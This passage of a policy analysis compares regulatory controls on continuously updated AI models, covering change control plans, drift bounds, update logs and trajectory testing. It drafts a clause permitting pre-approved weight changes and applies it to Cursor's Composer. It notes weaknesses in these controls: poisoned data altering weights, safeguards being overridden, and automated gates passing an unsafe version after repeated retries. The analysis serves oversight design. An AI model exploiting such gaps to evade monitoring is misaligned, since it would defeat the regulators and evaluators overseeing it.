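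| Change control plan | The same harms, with pass marks set in advance | Harms that nobody listed | Fairly easy from test records | Fast within the plan | Low to moderate |
| Drift bounds | Gradual loss of refusals; new abilities | Small changes with large effects | Moderate, once there is an agreed measure | Fast until the model reaches the limit | Low |
| Stable and learning parts | Damage to built-in safeguards | The learning part can override the stable one | Easy for the stable part | Fast | Low |
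| Update logs | None directly; they help to trace injuries | Don't stop anything in advance | Depends on honest records | Faster diagnosis | Low, apart from privacy |
| Provably safe updates | Any harm with a written test, even under poisoning | Too restrictive for large models | Fairly easy to recheck the proof | Fast within the safe region | High, because the model learns less |
| Trajectory testing | Slow changes in goals and habits, including through memory | Rare paths and clever attackers | Hard | Fast | Moderate |
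| Oversight by type | Dangerous new abilities | Harmless-looking updates | Moderate | Fast for safety fixes | Low to moderate |
| Regular inspections | Slow-growing problems across the company | Short failures between visits | Moderate, with good access | Fast | Low |

The gate's main advantage is that a regulator could start using it now. Provably safe updates and trajectory testing could eventually allow more learning at less risk, but neither is ready for a leading model. Drift bounds need an agreed measure of drift, and logs and inspections mostly find problems after users have encountered them.

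A change control plan is the most practical alternative, and it is compatible with the gate. A drafter could add it as another clause:

> (7) An operator may release changed weights without a separate evaluation if the regulator has approved in advance the permitted changes, the tests each version must pass, and the minimum scores relative to the last fully evaluated version. The operator must restore that version if the model in service falls below those scores.

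Under this clause, Cursor could let software approve a new version of Composer, as long as the approved tests covered refusals and security as well as coding. Cursor would still have to use data at least 14 days old, because clause 7 removes only the evaluation. A drafter could shorten that limit for products whose operators screen accounts well, but attackers could then use poisoned data to change the weights sooner.

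Automatic approval could let an unsafe version through after repeated attempts, a pattern that a human reviewer might notice. If an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests by luck, a company that kept producing unsafe versions until one passed would have a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test questions after each failure. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that outside evaluators examine the model again and add problems that nobody had listed.
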